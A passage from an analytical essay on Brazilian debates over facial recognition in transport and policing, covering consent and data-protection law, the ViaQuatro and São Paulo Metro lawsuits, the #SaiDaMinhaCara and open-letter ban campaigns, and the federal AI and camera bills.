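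Peña and Varon apply this to people who accept a dominant platform's terms because the alternative is some degree of digital exclusion. They want consent to be active, informed, specific, freely given and reversible, and they argue that a single click on "agree" can't meet all these conditions. Better information doesn't solve the problem, because a user who understands the terms perfectly can still only accept or refuse them.

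In 2021 Silva and Varon extended the argument to the state. They conclude that there is no real consent to the terms of a government app, because anyone who rejects them loses access to the service. They say the same of surveillance cameras, which people have no way to decline. They also object that people gave their photos to the traffic department to get a driving licence, not to supply a face-matching service for companies.

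The argument is strongest where people lose the most by refusing facial recognition. Students who can afford the full fare can pay it to avoid the turnstile check, but those who can't afford it have to stop travelling. The argument is weaker for air passengers who can still board with an identity card, because they have a real choice.

A transport authority could accept all this and still argue that it doesn't need consent, just as the state doesn't need consent to collect taxes. Peña and Varon themselves note that consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the European Union's data protection regulation. The others include legal obligation and the public interest.

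Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) treats biometric data as sensitive, but article 11 lets public bodies process it without consent when this is indispensable for carrying out public policies set out in laws or regulations. Another clause allows processing without consent to prevent fraud when an electronic system identifies or authenticates a person, unless that person's fundamental rights should prevail. A bus operator could plausibly rely on the fraud clause, but it would still have to tell passengers how it uses their facial data and show that it couldn't do without the checks. That is hard to show with only the number of blocked cards.

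Mendonça (2024), in *Os riscos do reconhecimento facial para a persecução penal*, quotes article 4 of the LGPD, which excludes data processing done exclusively for public security or criminal investigation. According to Ramiro and Cruz (2023), in *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance*, the LGPD leaves this area to a specific law, which must limit processing to proportionate and strictly necessary measures. A commission of jurists proposed a draft at the end of 2020, but Congress had not passed such a law when Ramiro and Cruz wrote. Police cameras were therefore subject to less detailed data protection rules than bus turnstiles, although the constitution still applied to both.

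The consent argument is better used to explain why operators should still have to justify a facial recognition system when passengers appear to agree to it. It does not show that public face checks are illegal. Peña and Varon discuss scholars such as Helen Nissenbaum, who would set fair limits on how data flow instead of trying to perfect consent. Such limits resemble the safeguards Varon had demanded in Congress.

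### Two cases in the São Paulo courts

The lack of consent carried more weight in court when the purpose was advertising. In August 2018 the consumer institute Idec sued ViaQuatro, the private company that runs the Yellow Line of São Paulo's metro. ViaQuatro had installed cameras at advertising panels, and software estimated the emotion, gender and age of the people in front of them. The software didn't need to know who anybody was, so this was neither identification nor verification. Idec prepared the case with the surveillance research network Lavits and a University of São Paulo law programme, and the state Public Defender's Office joined as co-plaintiff.

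The LGPD was not yet in force, so the plaintiffs relied on consumer law. In 2021 the court ordered ViaQuatro to pay R$100,000 and barred it from restarting the project. The judge had no doubt that the company had captured passengers' images without consent for commercial purposes, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use*. The ruling also said that consent is valid only if people receive clear and specific information, one of the conditions Peña and Varon had listed.

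In the second case, the state-owned Metro company announced a R$58.6 million monitoring system for lines 1, 2 and 3 in February 2020. A year later the state legislature passed the bill, opposed by ITS Rio and other groups, to authorise facial recognition in stations. The governor vetoed it, but Ramiro and Cruz note that he did so because it interfered with the rail companies' powers, not because of passengers' rights. The Metro's monitoring project continued.

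In March 2022 Idec, the state and federal Public Defenders' Offices, the free expression group Article 19, the media collective Intervozes and the human rights lawyers' collective CADHu sued the Metro for at least R$42 million in collective damages. They argued that the company was processing passengers' faces without consent or adequate transparency, and that it had not properly assessed the risks. On 23 March a court ordered the Metro to suspend facial recognition while the case continued.

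The company replied that its system "rigorously obeys" the LGPD. But Ramiro and Cruz report that the court found no evidence that the Metro would use the system only for public security. Article 4 of the law excludes only processing done exclusively for that purpose, so a transport company that also wants to use the images for something else has to meet the law's ordinary requirements.

Ramiro and Cruz name the plaintiffs in both cases, and Coding Rights is not among them. It worked with Idec and Lavits on a campaign for bans in 2022, but its allies, not Varon, brought the lawsuits.

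The outcomes of the cases are less clear. Ramiro and Cruz mention no appeal by ViaQuatro, and a higher court may have changed the ruling since they wrote in March 2023. The Metro appealed against the suspension, but the court rejected its argument in mid-April 2022, according to Global Voices. In 2024 Mendonça described the case as still pending and wrote about facial recognition on the metro as a future possibility. It is uncertain whether the suspension remains in force.

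### Rio's transport cameras

In Rio de Janeiro, transport operators have connected their cameras to a facial recognition system controlled by the state's Military Police. The force can use more than 1,000 cameras in stations and along roads, according to Expresso Carioca. The system is used for identification rather than verification, so an error can lead to an arrest and not just a lost pass.

The authorities defend the cameras as an effective way to fight crime. Stations are a good place to look for fugitives because so many people pass through them. But a commuter who resembles a wanted person may set off alerts repeatedly, and can't avoid the cameras without giving up the train. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that on one day of police use around Rio's Maracanã stadium, 63% of the people detained were the wrong people. One day is a small sample, and he did not give the number of detentions,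 but it is a poor record for a system that the police have since extended to commuters.

Police interest in transport cameras probably began earlier. Santos obtained turnstile images from bus companies in the Federal District in 2018 and wrote that he was the first person to request them for non-police purposes. That suggests the police had already requested some, only months after the cameras became compulsory as a measure against pass sharing.

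The São Paulo police network that Nogueira described in 2026 also uses metro data, but it is unclear whether those data include face matches from the three lines in the 2022 lawsuit.

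## From safeguards to a ban: the campaigns and the bills

In 2019, Varon asked Congress for safeguards: precautions, transparency, supervision and remedies. Her organisation, Coding Rights, began helping legislators file bills for a ban in December 2021, three months before a court suspended the São Paulo Metro's system.

The January 2021 study came between the two. In it, Silva and Varon recommended that governments and companies disclose how they collect, process and store data, and that civil society oversee the databases and algorithms. They asked for easier ways to report abuse, and for courts to punish the police and the state when a false positive puts an innocent person's liberty at risk. They also wanted states to make the technology inclusive, and suggested working with programmers committed to that aim, but they did not recommend a ban.

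They even saw some possible benefits, writing that systems that treat gender flexibly could strengthen gender policy and that trans people might "hack" the technology for their own ends. Fernanda Monteiro, the digital security researcher they interviewed, was more doubtful. She thought greater transparency was one of the few available solutions, but not a definitive one, because the officials and corporations that hold the data want to keep control of it.

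Neither the study nor the later campaign's launch statement explains the move to a ban. Part of the difference is that the study was mostly about government identity checks, while the bills were about public spaces. Someone can consistently want a pension app to work for trans people and want street cameras removed. But Varon's 2019 slides were about police cameras, and her demand on those did harden. She came closest to giving a reason at the 2022 launch, when she said "many experiences" had shown certain uses of technology to be racist, transphobic and exclusionary. Wrongful arrests since 2019 could well have weakened her faith in safeguards, but she did not say they had changed her mind.

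### #SaiDaMinhaCara

Four organisations started #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get out of my face"): Coding Rights, the consumer institute Idec, CESeC and MediaLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro that belongs to the Lavits network. Pablo Nunes of CESeC told Brasil de Fato that the organisations wrote a model bill to ban facial recognition at state and municipal level, then approached legislators. Dani Monteiro, in Rio's state assembly, and Reimont, in the city council, were the first to file bills, both on 8 December 2021.

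The public launch followed on 21 June 2022. By then, more than 50 legislators had joined, with bills in 12 states and the Federal District, according to Coding Rights' *Legislators from all regions of Brazil present bills to ban facial recognition*. Vanessa Koetz of Coding Rights said the organisers had sought out state and municipal politicians to make the demand more concrete to the public. The choice also made practical sense, because state governments run most of the police and many cities buy their own cameras. But campaigners have to win over each legislature separately, and a city council has little power over a state police force.

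Coding Rights described the initiative as a "cross-party consensus", which overstates its breadth. Monteiro's PSOL and Reimont's PT are both left-wing parties, and well-known supporters such as Erika Hilton and Benedita da Silva also belong to parties on the left. The list of supporters includes only six names from São Paulo's 55-seat city council.

The bills did not stop Smart Sampa in São Paulo or the police cameras in Rio. State politics has also moved toward surveillance. *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* (Bocchini, 2026) reports on a dossier by the racial justice group IDMJR, which found 183 legislative proposals on artificial intelligence in five state assemblies between 2023 and 2025. The proposals focused far more on control and surveillance than on subjects such as education. All five states were among the 12 where #SaiDaMinhaCara had found legislators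 to present bills.

The organisers appealed to cost to try to persuade politicians who don't worry much about surveillance. Bahia had announced a R$665 million expansion to more than 70 municipalities, some of them short of money for schools and hospitals. Coding Rights argued that even "donated" cameras are expensive, because the government pays the staff while the company tests its algorithm on residents' faces and improves its chances of winning the next contract. This argument assumes that the cameras achieve little. The São Paulo crime study that Nunes reported supports that assumption, but a city that believed its cameras prevented robberies could reasonably decide to pay for them.

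### What the technology companies had promised

At the launch, Varon said that even the technology giants, with their huge databases and processing power, were not selling their facial recognition software for policing, and asked why anyone would think it "good enough to be spread across our streets". Coding Rights named IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as companies that no longer sold such technology to state authorities or for policing.

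The three companies' promises in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, were narrower. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition product for a year and later extended the pause. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police departments in the United States until there was a national law, a promise that did not cover Brazilian police. A separate open letter that Coding Rights signed in 2022 more accurately described Amazon, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as having "rethought the use of these tools in some contexts".

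The withdrawals are also weak evidence that the software was not good enough. Coding Rights attributed them to the companies' fear of being accused of fuelling racism and police violence, which a company could have even if its product were very accurate. The withdrawals did not leave Brazilian police short of suppliers either, since Coding Rights complained in the same statement that many other companies were signing million-dollar deals with governments.

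### Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira

The open letter came from a wider campaign, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"). It is dated 8 March 2022, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, emailed it to the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence on 20 June, the day before the #SaiDaMinhaCara launch. Coding Rights and its three partners in #SaiDaMinhaCara all signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022). The English version, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira's *Open Letter to Ban the Use of Digital Facial Recognition Technologies*, lists nearly 60 organisations. The letter is a joint position that Coding Rights endorsed, so its wording can't be attributed to Varon.

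The signatories ask for "a ban, not just a moratorium". A moratorium would suspend the cameras until somebody fixed the problems or passed a law, and they believe the problems can't be fixed. They want every level of government to prohibit facial recognition in public security, including systems hired from private companies. Governments would have to end existing projects, even those in which policing is only a secondary purpose, and help the people harmed seek redress. Development banks would stop funding the projects, and companies would stop supplying them. The signatories also want public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection authority to work for the ban, in court if necessary.

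One of their demands, for impact reports on each project from its conception to its end, resembles what Varon wanted in 2019. The reports would cover spending, stops, arrests and the rates of false positives and false negatives. Such information could have helped legislators decide whether to allow a system in 2019, but here it would mainly document one that was closing down.

### What each proposal would forbid

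The two campaigns overlap but differ in scope. #SaiDaMinhaCara concerns facial recognition in public spaces, so it could affect a shop's camera pointed at the pavement, depending on the wording of the local bill. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira concerns its use for public security, and would also cover an officer who scans a face with a phone during a raid on private property. That campaign's December 2022 booklet, by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), distinguishes facial recognition from photographic recognition, the practice of showing a witness photos of possible suspects.

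Two federal bills are more permissive. Bill 2338/2023, the general artificial intelligence bill, would restrict real-time facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for the police. Bill 1828/2023 would set rules for using the technology in streets, stations and public buildings.

| Proposal | Main rule | Exceptions or permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| #SaiDaMinhaCara | Ban in public spaces | None in the launch statement |
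| Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira | Ban in public security | None |
| Bill 2338/2023, Senate text | Ban on real-time identification at a distance in public spaces | Criminal investigations, missing people, some crimes in progress, arrest warrants |
| Bill 1828/2023, Chamber text of July 2026 | Permission with limits | Streets, stations, trains and public buildings |

None of these would clearly have helped the people in the 2021 study. Neither campaign covers the selfies people take at home for a pension app, which have nothing to do with policing. Bus turnstiles are harder to classify. They could count as public spaces under a local bill, and the open letter would apply if police used the images, as they may have done in the Federal District. But a student whose pass the software wrongly blocks needs a quick appeal more than a ban on police cameras. The 2021 demands for transparency and oversight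 are still more relevant to verification.

### Would an accurate system be acceptable?

Much of the evidence against facial recognition is about its mistakes. The open letter cites British police trials in which 98% of the matches flagged up to 2018 were wrong. Newer systems can be far more accurate, as the Western Australian trial suggests, so a campaign based only on errors would weaken as the software improved.

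Coding Rights also argues that even perfect systems would "usher in a regime of mass surveillance in public spaces". If a flawless camera network scanned a million faces and picked out all 100 wanted people among them, nobody would be wrongfully arrested, but the system would also have checked 999,900 people whom the police had no reason to check and who could not refuse. The signatories of the open letter say that such scanning treats everyone as guilty and undermines the presumption of innocence.

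Taken literally, the claim about innocence is too strong. An officer looking for a fugitive at a station, using a photo she has memorized, also looks at everybody, and few people would say she has accused them all. The legal presumption of innocence mainly concerns how the state proves guilt, and a scan that finds no match proves nothing against anyone.

A camera network differs from the officer in scale and memory, though. She can remember a few faces and soon forgets the people who walked past. The network can look for thousands of people at every station at once and, if its operator keeps the data, reconstruct months of a person's movements. The operator of a network built to find robbers can also use it to find everyone who attended a protest just by loading new photos, and the more accurate the network is, the better this works. People who know this may stay away from protests even if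 nobody ever misuses the system, which is the self-censorship that the signatories fear.

This also puts the open letter at odds with one of Silva and Varon's earlier recommendations, which was to make the technology more inclusive. The signatories argue that adapting the software to a diverse population would make persecuted groups easier to identify and track. Both positions can be right, because accurate recognition helps a trans woman use her pension app but may harm her when police cameras use it.

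The signatories also say that even proven benefits would not justify the loss of privacy. That position makes crime statistics almost irrelevant to their case, and it will not persuade many readers. Police would probably not have caught all the fugitives found through Smart Sampa without the cameras, so a total ban means accepting that some stay free. The argument for a ban is more convincing if it rests on the risk of abuse by police forces that already resist scrutiny than if it treats every scan as an intolerable harm.

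### Warrants, audits and missing people

Someone who accepts the danger of mass surveillance could still prefer strict limits to a ban. For example, a judge might authorise a search for one dangerous suspect, in one district, for a week. Searching for one person instead of the 10,000 on the list in the earlier example would lower the rate of false matches from one per thousand passers-by to one per ten million.

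A warrant of this kind does less to limit surveillance, because the cameras still have to check every face to find one person. But they would do so for a week rather than permanently, and the police would need to persuade a judge before changing the list. It matters what the judge has authorised, because a judge who orders a man's arrest has not decided that police may scan a whole city for him. A law that lets police search for anyone with an open arrest warrant leaves the present system largely as it is.

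Searching for missing people is perhaps the hardest case for a total ban, because the search can be short, the watchlist can contain one person, and the family usually wants it. The version of Bill 1828/2023 described in Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) would require a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and the possibility of an audit. But the city needs to have the cameras and software in place beforehand, so an exception for rare emergencies can preserve a network that police could use every day.

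Some of the technology's critics also propose safeguards. The 2025 survey by CESeC and the federal Public Defender's Office recommended regular independent audits, limits on how long biometric data are stored, and closer control of private operators, according to O Jacaré. Its researchers also wanted investigators to obtain judicial authorisation before using information from facial recognition. Because this authorisation would come after the scan, it would protect suspects more than passers-by. CESeC had co-written the model bill for a ban, and its researchers hoped the survey's findings would guide Congress on Bill 2338/2023. Wanting a ban and asking for limits in the meantime is reasonable when the cameras are already running, but limits may make the system look acceptable and so harder to remove.

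### The bills in Congress

Bill 2338/2023 grew out of the work of the commission of jurists that had received the open letter. Varon also sent Coding Rights' work on artificial intelligence to a Senate commission. Coalizão Direitos na Rede supported regulation in some fields but wanted more than regulation for police cameras. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) called regulation a fundamental mechanism against structural discrimination and a way to allow responsible uses. In May 2024, the campaign and its allies proposed amendments to the bill's list of prohibited systems, naming facial recognition in public security and permissive rules on autonomous weapons as problems to address (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024).

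The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that it restricted real-time facial recognition in public spaces "except in specific situations". The article also reported that the same kind of system could be low-risk when used to unlock a phone and high-risk when used to monitor a crowd. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

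One exception to the Senate text's prohibition lets police use real-time identification to investigate a crime if a judge authorises it first. But a separate exception lets them use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants, which is what Smart Sampa's watchlist is for. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, published in December 2025 with the coalition and the campaign, objects that the exceptions cover every current use in policing and criminal prosecution, with no governance rules attached.

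By contrast, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called the Senate's version "too restrictive" and said that restricting facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. If the coalition is right about the exceptions, the Senate's text seems unlikely to stop any existing police programme. Ribeiro may have been more concerned about future uses, or about the bill's classification of the technology as an "excessive risk", which could give defendants and public defenders an argument in court.

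The coalition's request was milder than the open letter. The coalition asked Ribeiro for controls and limits on police use, and said that impact assessments, independent studies and public consultation should come before any new system. This is close to what Varon had wanted in 2019. The statement also describes such use as manifestly unconstitutional, which would normally be a reason to forbid it. The coalition most likely asked for limits instead of a ban for tactical reasons, since the Chamber was considering looser rules and a total ban had little chance there.

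The organisations also argue in the statement that principles of the data protection law such as purpose, necessity and accountability still apply to the police, contrary to a common reading of the law's exclusion of public security. They cite a 2023 technical note by the data protection authority in support. If courts accept this argument, campaigners could challenge a camera programme without waiting for Congress.

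In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text of the AI bill and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026).

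The coalition made most of the public case in this later dispute, and Varon was not a prominent voice. CODA-MADICS's *Reenchantment Technologies* (2026) announced her June 2026 webinar on science fiction, ancestral technologies and the colonial origins of ideas about progress. Her remarks at the 2022 launch are a better guide to her position on a ban than the coalition's later compromises.

Meanwhile, the Chamber sent Bill 1828/2023 to the Senate, where it was awaiting its first procedural decision as of 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). Its official summary covers public bodies and operators of essential public services, so it could apply to bus companies as well as police. The July version prohibited "mass surveillance" but permitted facial recognition on streets, on station platforms and inside trains. Coding Rights considers scanning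 everyone on a platform to be mass surveillance. Unless the final law defines the term, the police and the courts will have to decide whether it covers such scanning.
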